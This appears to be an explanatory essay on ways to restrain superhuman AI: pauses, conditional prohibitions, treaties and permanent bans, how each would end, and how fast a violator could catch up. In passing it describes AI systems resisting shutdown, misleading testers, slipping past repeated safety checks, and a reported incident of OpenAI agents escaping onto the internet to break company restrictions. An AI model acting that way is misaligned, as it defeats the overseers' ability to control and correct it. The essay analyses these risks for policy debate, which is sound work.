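# Indefinite restraint on superhuman AI, or a pause to buy time for alignment

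## What is the disagreement about?

Superhuman AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work and can act on its own. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies aim to do so within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. One proposed answer to the dangers is not to build it. People who take the dangers seriously disagree about whether a refusal to build it could last permanently and, if not, whether it could end safely before researchers have learned to make such systems do what their developers intend.

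Definitions of superintelligence differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines it as AI that is far better than any expert at basically every cognitive task where such performance is possible, which rules out tasks like tic-tac-toe. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026 sets a much lower threshold. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Models on sale in 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks.

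### Alignment and sociotechnical safety

Technical alignment is research on making an AI system's goals and behaviour reliably what its developers intend. It is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing down its goals. They reward some outputs, discourage others, and hope the system picks up the aim behind the rewards. A system can also score well for other reasons, such as having learned what its examiners look for, and it can then look the same from outside as one that has picked up the aim.

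Carlsmith's concern is loss of control. Power is useful for so many goals that a capable system with the wrong goal may have reason to resist shutdown, mislead its testers or acquire resources nobody gave it. If enough systems do this and people fail to correct them, these AIs come to hold most of the power in the world, and people die or lose their say in how it is run.

Researchers at the leading companies do not claim to have solved alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. In 2025, a researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposed surrounding each model with half a dozen "bumpers", separate checks meant to catch a misaligned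 model so that its developers can correct it and try again. The researcher conceded that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that using the same checks many times creates pressure towards models that slip past them.

Even people who want to slow down disagree about how much alignment work remains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that "it is possible to build AI safely". Eli Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and disagrees about the timetable. Lifland does not think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research.

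Sociotechnical safety is broader than alignment. It means reducing harm from AI through institutions, law, incentives and decisions about what to build and deploy, as well as through the system's design. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that only a sociotechnical approach "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". A related but older approach is system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around software in dangerous settings. According to Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), its central claim is that safety is a property of a whole that includes the model, its software, the people who operate and use it, and the organisation around them, so it cannot be determined from the model alone. On this view, the licensing of key employees and the effect of the courts on accident investigations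 are also safety matters.

A decision not to train a system, or not to deploy one, is a sociotechnical measure in this sense, and probably the bluntest. It acts on people, including company boards, legislators and chip suppliers. It also works when alignment fails, because it does not depend on the system's goals. A training method, by contrast, has to instil the right goals, and a monitor has to notice the wrong ones.

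Not deploying a model protects less than not training it, since the developer can still run a trained model. The public learned in July 2026 that more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

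### Four things that people call a pause

Restraint is any deliberate limit on developing more capable AI, whatever its length. In public argument, people often call every such limit a pause, which hides the biggest difference between them, how they end. Some have an exit condition, a state of affairs in which the people who imposed the restraint would relax or lift it. Others have a set end date or no specified end.

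- A pause with a date ends on the calendar. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).
- A conditional prohibition has no end date and lifts once stated conditions hold. The 2025 petition, which its organisers announced under the headline *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.
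- Indefinite restraint has neither an end date nor a stated condition for ending. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith describes a position of this kind: shut down basically all AI development, and work out what comes next "once we've stabilized the situation".
- A permanent ban is restraint that its authors intend never to end. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI for good.

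In practice, people use the labels "pause" and "ban" inconsistently. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, described Anthropic's delay as a pause, yet in the same essay Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the 2025 petition as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, said the petition was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Sanders and Casar bill would do both, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The bill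 is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

People who propose a pause with an end date, or a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, accept that work may resume and that someone will have to ask whether resuming is safe. Indefinite restraint postpones that question, while supporters of a permanent ban think it need never come up.

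### Carlsmith's vocabulary

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) provides useful terms for how restraint and alignment fit together. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has made so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could make safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range, which depends on three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, which widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

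Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, and risk evaluation is a flashlight for finding it. Restraint is the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. An explorer who stands still without a lamp stays alive but never gets any further in. Real AI development also involves many developers, and one developer's caution does not make the others cautious.

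Restraint can involve halting further progress, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, and approving the next step once it is safe enough, which is called green-lighting. Green-lighting requires someone competent to judge whether the step is safe enough. Within one country, a developer could submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use) to a regulator that builds no AI of its own. If the regulator confirms that the risk is below an agreed level, the result is verified safety, which always means evidence that someone other than the developer has checked.

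A regime that only blocks further AI progress does not need this machinery, and Carlsmith grants that such a regime might be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough, but doubts that it could hold for decades. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith favours a standing system that requires approval for each new level of capability, rather than a single long pause after which the old race starts again.

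The remaining distinction is between three outcomes. Carlsmith wants to avoid loss of control and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. People *solve* the alignment problem if they build superintelligent agents, keep control of them, and can safely use their main useful abilities. They *handle* it if they build the agents and keep control but can use them safely only within narrow limits, such as for mathematics research or in a very restrictive environment. They *avoid* it if they do not build superintelligent agents.

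Carlsmith observes that humanity is currently avoiding the alignment problem, "though perhaps, not for much longer". He calls staying safe but giving up the main benefits of superhuman AI "costly non-failure", an outcome to accept if necessary. Avoiding the problem need not mean giving up all of these benefits, since narrower AI or enhanced human minds might deliver many of them.

Every form of restraint on superhuman AI is a way of avoiding the alignment problem. In 2024 notes also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith pointed out that unless avoidance keeps people from ever building superintelligent agents, they will eventually either handle the problem or fail to.

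### The argument in five steps

The case that restraint needs alignment develops that observation:

1. Not building superhuman AI removes the risk from it for as long as the refusal holds.
2. The refusal will end, either because people choose to end it or because it fails.
3. Someone then builds superhuman AI.
4. That is acceptable only if the system is aligned or its safety verified.
5. So restraint needs technical alignment as a complement.

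Whether restraint and alignment research are complements depends heavily on whether the restraint ends. In the economic sense, two measures are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Suppose that superhuman AI built today would carry a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Twenty years of restraint without any progress on alignment would still be worth having, because those years would be free of that danger, but the risk afterwards would again be 40 per cent. If research during those years cut the risk to 5 per cent, the same restraint would have achieved far more. The restraint would also help the research by giving it time. But if the restraint never ended, alignment research would add nothing to it, and greater confidence that it would last would make the research less worth doing. The two would then be substitutes.

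The conclusion in step 5 also rests on an unstated assumption that verifying the safety of a superhuman system itself takes progress in alignment research. Step 4 allows for either an aligned system or one whose safety somebody has verified. If inspectors could show that a misaligned system was securely contained, restraint might end without anyone having solved alignment.

Critics have disputed every step of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, objects to the claim that not building removes the risk, since refusing may simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Refusing also does not reduce the background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than superhuman AI. Supporters of a permanent ban deny that the refusal has to end, whereas Carlsmith expects any attempt never to build superintelligence to be too leaky to last. Others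 doubt that the end of restraint must bring superhuman AI. Anthony Aguirre, whose proposal Carlsmith discusses, would have people build AI tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability.

OpenAI supports the standard in step 4. It wrote in November 2025 that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, as Rediff (2025) reported. Critics object to the standard for opposite reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a model that Carlsmith summarises, counts the deaths that occur during a delay and concludes that delays of a decade or more generally do more harm than good for people now alive. Stop AI thinks the standard cannot be met, because no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe for ever.

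Some people who want development to stop regard alignment research as part of the danger, as *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues in Scientific American. A separate, sociotechnical objection draws on Dobbe's view that safety belongs to the whole system of people, organisations and machines. If that is right, an aligned model could still be part of an unsafe system, and solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting a restraint.

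## How do the main proposals say restraint should end?

Most people who campaign against building superhuman AI expect that somebody will eventually be allowed to build it, though this is easy to miss in their petitions and draft laws. One draft treaty, for example, has unlimited duration even though its authors hope that governments will eventually lift it. The proposals differ in what would end the restraint. Some require a finding about AI, such as agreement among scientists that the work is safe, while others require only that a government finish writing its rules.

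### From six months to a scientific consensus

The best-known proposal for a pause gave a minimum length for a voluntary halt but no length for a government moratorium. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Sanders's Senate office quoted both demands in support of a bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* in 2026.

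The laboratories did not pause. Amodei has since written that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers and nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Any pause with a fixed end date is open to a similar objection, because it ends whether or not researchers have learned anything.

In October 2025 the institute replaced the date with two conditions. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which turns the demand into a draft treaty.

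Both conditions have to hold, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists had agreed that the work was safe. The signatories did not say how broad the scientific consensus must be, whose agreement counts toward it, or who would declare that it exists. They wrote "controllably" and did not mention alignment, so a consensus that people could securely contain a misaligned superintelligence would satisfy the first condition as written. Because the consensus concerns how the work "will be done", scientists would have to reach it before anyone had built the system they were judging.

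### A treaty of unlimited duration

Scher and three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise build more capable systems with the same amount of computing.

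Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They leave the details open to debate, but suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over several years of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
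- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

World leaders might add other requirements, such as ones on unemployment or the concentration of power. Half of the suggested conditions concern alignment, and elsewhere the paper says the halt should last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". Under the fourth condition, a supervised project would follow the halt, rather than a renewed race between companies.

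These conditions appear in the explanation accompanying the treaty, but the articles on revision and duration do not repeat them. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and under Article XIV an amendment takes effect when an Executive Council reaches consensus on it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could keep the restrictions in place even after the world had met every condition. They could also agree to lift the restrictions early. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but states outside the council could only recommend changes. Smaller adjustments would be easier, because a technical body could revise details such as the training thresholds after testing new models, subject to the council's veto. In principle, the limits could therefore rise in steps long before anyone repealed them.

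A treaty of "unlimited duration" has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily last for ever. The phrase is ordinary treaty language, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses it.

Leaving the treaty would not free a country to build superintelligence. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition the drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The drafters found little precedent for such demanding terms. They had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation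 Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

The word "premature" in the paper's title suggests that the ban is not meant to be permanent, though the plan can read that way. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "it would be great if at one point we built a superintelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, defends a strictly enforced international ban but ends by saying that eighty years' delay "might well be enough".

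Scher and colleagues also describe an unwanted ending, because they are not sure the agreement would last as long as it needs to. World leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. If they scrapped it, the restraint would end because it was failing, whether or not researchers had solved alignment.

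### A ban meant to be permanent

Sanders' *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence". No prominent American politician had sought an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled later that month contains both measures, which end in different ways.

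The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a model and obtain its approval before releasing one to the public. The pause would therefore end when the department was ready, whatever the state of the science. Safety would become the test again only when the department judged each model. The other bill, which Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would similarly block the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law.

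The ban on superintelligence has no such ending, and only a later Congress could lift it, by changing the law. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Whether the ban would cover a superintelligence that people could control depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders's essay describes it as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". On that description, a system that reliably stayed under control would fall outside what Sanders wants to ban, so alignment offers a way out. But Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence by its abilities alone, so a perfectly obedient system that matched people across a broad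 range of tasks would still be illegal.

The two lawmakers' case for the bill is closer to the essay than to the definition. Sanders argues that the companies admit to losing control of their products and so should not make them more advanced. Casar wants to ban systems that are "too powerful to control". Both are reasons to forbid superintelligence now, and both would weaken if researchers learned to control it. In a Senate speech in December 2026, Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His argument rests on uncertainty, which research could reduce. At least one supporter of the bill seems to have a shorter ban in mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable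 future", Cappelletti reported.

Stop AI's claim that no experiment could prove a superhuman AI system safe forever better supports a permanent ban. If the claim is true, better alignment research would not produce that proof, and requiring it before lifting a ban would make the ban permanent in practice.

The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill could also keep many of the paused systems illegal after the pause ends. Its definition of superintelligence starts at human level, and the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some models were already lying to their users in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. On a strict reading, systems with any of these abilities would stay illegal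 unless their developers could remove the abilities under the department's supervision.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes slowing AI development, but writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give a team of evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments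 would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

Pacing does not end at a single moment, because the exit condition applies to one model at a time and a company that meets it moves on to the next model. This resembles the standing approval system that Carlsmith favours, except that Amodei's first step relies on a company's own commitment until governments make it compulsory. Sanders's office has little faith in such commitments. It pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all previously promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused them of taking no meaningful steps to back up those promises.

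The proposals differ on how much time is needed. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan with five others in July 2026 to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to prepare for decades.

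The proposals range from one year to eighty in large part because their proponents disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that current models can teach us a lot about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Scher and colleagues think the field has made little progress. They also reject the hope that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, making a short pause sufficient. They argue that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create, and that either kind might itself be misaligned. They call relying on such systems "an irresponsible gamble". Amodei and MIRI's researchers roughly agree on the condition for ending restraint, but disagree about whether the world could meet it in two years or in fifty.

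### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, puts less weight on buying time. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) considers how governments could close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. He wants AI to remain a tool that people use. He compares his proposed limits to those on eugenics and weapons of mass destruction, which governments did not adopt as temporary measures until a safer version arrived.

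Aguirre says governments must prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage others, such as powerful general systems like those that already exist. The prohibition would need international agreement, because developers could avoid a local ban by moving. To enforce the rules, Aguirre would build controls into AI chips. An authority could license a chip for a limited amount of training or use, after which its owner would need new permission. If each licence covered a small enough amount, the authority could switch a model off by not renewing the licence.

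Under such licences, permission to run metered chips expires unless somebody decides to renew it. An ordinary prohibition stays in force until somebody lifts it, but enforcing it requires somebody to notice each violation and respond. With expiring licences, a government could relax its limits a little, watch the results and tighten them again. The licences could support either a permanent prohibition or a gradual exit, so their existence does not settle which to choose.

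Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, stresses when a prohibition should begin. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, urges governments to act at once and not wait for "another warning shot".

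Much of the public argument in 2026 was likewise about how restraint could start. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei took a similar position on slowing down in February, according to Sanders's Senate office. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A condition for starting can be hard to meet, but it is easier to check than a condition for ending because it depends on whether other companies and countries have joined.

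### The terms side by side

| Proposal | What it stops | For how long | What ends it | Who decides | Does it name alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Not as a condition for ending |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | No, but it requires safety and control |
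| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited, potentially decades | Suggested: proven alignment methods, misuse controls, a monitored global project | Executive Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Aguirre, closing the gates | Runaway to superintelligence | No date | A decision by governments to reopen the gates | Governments, by international agreement | The stated aim is AI that stays a tool |
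| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI development | Until the regulator is ready | A working department, safety rules and model reviews | The new department | Not as a condition for ending |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Only a change in the law | Congress | Not as a condition for ending |
| Stop AI | Smarter-than-human AI | For ever | Nothing | Governments | It denies that anyone could show lasting safety |
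| Amodei, pacing | Nothing outright; progress slows | Perhaps an extra year or two | For each model, alignment and safeguards that outsiders confirm | Companies and evaluators, with governments later | Yes |

### Why leave the exit open?

Scher and colleagues don't fix an end date because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They would rather draft an agreement that permits a long halt, which world leaders can shorten, than one that runs out too early. If a ten-year treaty expired before the research was finished, every major power would have to agree to renew it, and any of them could refuse. Under a treaty of unlimited duration, any of them could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to end them.

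Scher and colleagues note that people who do not worry about misalignment might still support a halt because it would help with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. These supporters would want their own problems solved before the halt ended. If it ended on a precise technical condition, they would conclude that their concerns did not count, which may be why Scher and colleagues let world leaders add conditions. The 2025 statement probably also gained support by being vague, since its signatories could agree to wait for a scientific consensus without agreeing on what evidence should produce one.

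Drafters would find it harder to be precise about the technical test than about the date. To write the test now, they would have to specify what evidence, gathered with methods nobody has developed yet, would show that a system nobody has built is safe. Developers could also train their systems to pass a fixed test, which would make a pass less informative.

But leaving the exit terms open has drawbacks. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could believe that researchers had solved alignment while China did not, or China could pretend to doubt it because the halt suited its interests. The suggested conditions don't specify how many years of success make a track record, or how many experts can dissent before there is no consensus. A government has less reason to join if it expects its rival to block the exit forever. It may instead worry that its rival will declare alignment solved too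 early, although its own veto would protect it for as long as both stayed in the treaty.

The conditions for ending restraint that are easiest to check tend to be the least informative about safety. Anyone can tell whether six months have passed or a department has published its rules, but neither fact shows that the next model is safe to train. A consensus on alignment methods would be far better evidence, though people could argue for years about whether it existed. Amodei would have outside evaluators working within each company make the judgement. Identifiable people would then be responsible for it, but they would still have to tell an aligned model from one that had learned to look aligned.

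## Can restraint last without an end?

The terms for lifting a ban on superhuman AI matter only if the ban lasts long enough for someone to meet them. The ban can also end without anyone deciding to lift it, if a member cheats or a country outside the agreement builds it anyway. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe that enforcers could prevent this for as long as superhuman AI remains possible. How hard that would be depends largely on the resources a secret project needs, which shrink each year.

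### Chips are easier to police than ideas

Developers make AI more capable mainly by using more computation and finding better algorithms. Governments are well placed to control the computation. As Carlsmith points out, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and the manufacturer TSMC. The chips are specialised and expensive, and their data centres use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

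A researcher, by contrast, can carry an algorithm in their head. The United States might be satisfied that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a secret team was working on better training methods. Carlsmith compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge weapons programme at many sites for years.

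Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

Better algorithms weaken the controls on hardware too. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, the clusters that inspectors have to find shrink at the same rate. On that trend, within three years a single chip could do what 16 do now. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year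 as it did the year before. Together the two trends would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

Regulators could instead limit what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A limit on loss does not loosen as algorithms improve. But measuring loss requires access to the model, so the limit cannot catch an undiscovered project. It also misses capabilities a model gains in later training.

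### How fast could a violator catch up?

Suppose the leading developers stop and a violator continues with a fraction *f* of their computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, the violator reaches the leaders' level after *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months. Carlsmith uses a halving time of 8 months, an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). At that rate, a violator with 10 per cent of the leaders' computation would catch up in about 27 months (3.3 halvings), and one with 1 per cent in about 53 months (6.6 halvings).

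More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computation adds, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, but results from the three families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. They also estimated that better algorithms would have delivered roughly half of the recent yearly progress at the frontier even if nobody had used more computation.

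A violator that is catching up with existing models might do better still, because it knows that the goal is possible and can train its models on the outputs of better ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025. The main results were 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging, and the author's overall guess is 20-fold.

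| Fall in computation needed | Violator with 10% of the computation | Violator with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half every 14 months (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 47 months | 93 months |
| Half every 8 months (Carlsmith's figure) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Half every 5 months (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 17 months | 33 months |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20-fold a year (MIRI) | 9 months | 18 months |

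The last row is the least certain. The rates behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. One critic objected that this spread made the method unreliable and that newer models may be better at passing benchmarks than at anything else. The author accepted that nobody should trust the exact number but thought threefold was too low, and the critic agreed.

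If the leaders pause well short of superhuman AI, a violator that catches up with them still has to cover the remaining distance without anyone to copy. This is a good argument for stopping early. But the calculation assumes that the violator's share of computation stays fixed and that AI systems do not speed up the research, though Carlsmith thinks they could.

Open competitors need even less time to catch up than secret ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, they might gain a couple of years.

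### A ban would slow the research too

All these figures come from years in which companies were spending more and more on AI. During a ban, fewer people would work on algorithms, and they would have less computation for experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more computation can test more ideas. So Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause substantially reduced both the number of people working on algorithms and the computation available to them.

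*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect this. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from small models, those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models get larger. At one level of performance, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at a higher level it was 29 times as efficient. Extending that trend to the scale of 2023 gives a gain of hundreds of times.

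The team calculated that at very small scales the gain over a decade might be only twentyfold. At that rate, a violator with 10 per cent of the leaders' computation would need almost eight years to catch up. But no serious violator would work at that scale, because it is a hundred-millionth of the computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a single training run. The team's experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolations.

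A cap might also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that they found methods suited to large scales because companies were scaling up. Under a cap, they would have strong reason to look for methods that work on a few chips.

The best evidence that a cap on computation would not be enough by itself comes from MIRI, which supports a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100 chips. A quarter took hardly any computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true totals, including failed attempts, must be higher. The computation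 used to develop new innovations was also growing about two and a half times a year, so a cap might have more effect in future. Even so, Barnett concluded that caps would need to be combined with legal limits on research, which the MIRI treaty includes.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A team with a few chips could probably still discover many of the important methods, but would get less out of them than a company with a hundred thousand chips. Under a well-enforced ban, the computation needed would therefore probably take longer than 8 months to halve, though nobody knows how much longer. The 8-month figure is also an average, and progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at once. One good idea could make a ban that seemed secure much weaker, with little warning.

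Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps a fair amount longer, especially if it tightened its limits on computation over time. He thinks a pause lasting decades could fail because algorithms are difficult to restrict.

### The parties may stop finding it worthwhile

An agreement can also fail before anyone catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models two countries that pause but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The later a country broke the agreement, the faster it could advance and the less time its rival would have to respond. That time falls from 12 months to under 6 within two years. Each side then has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

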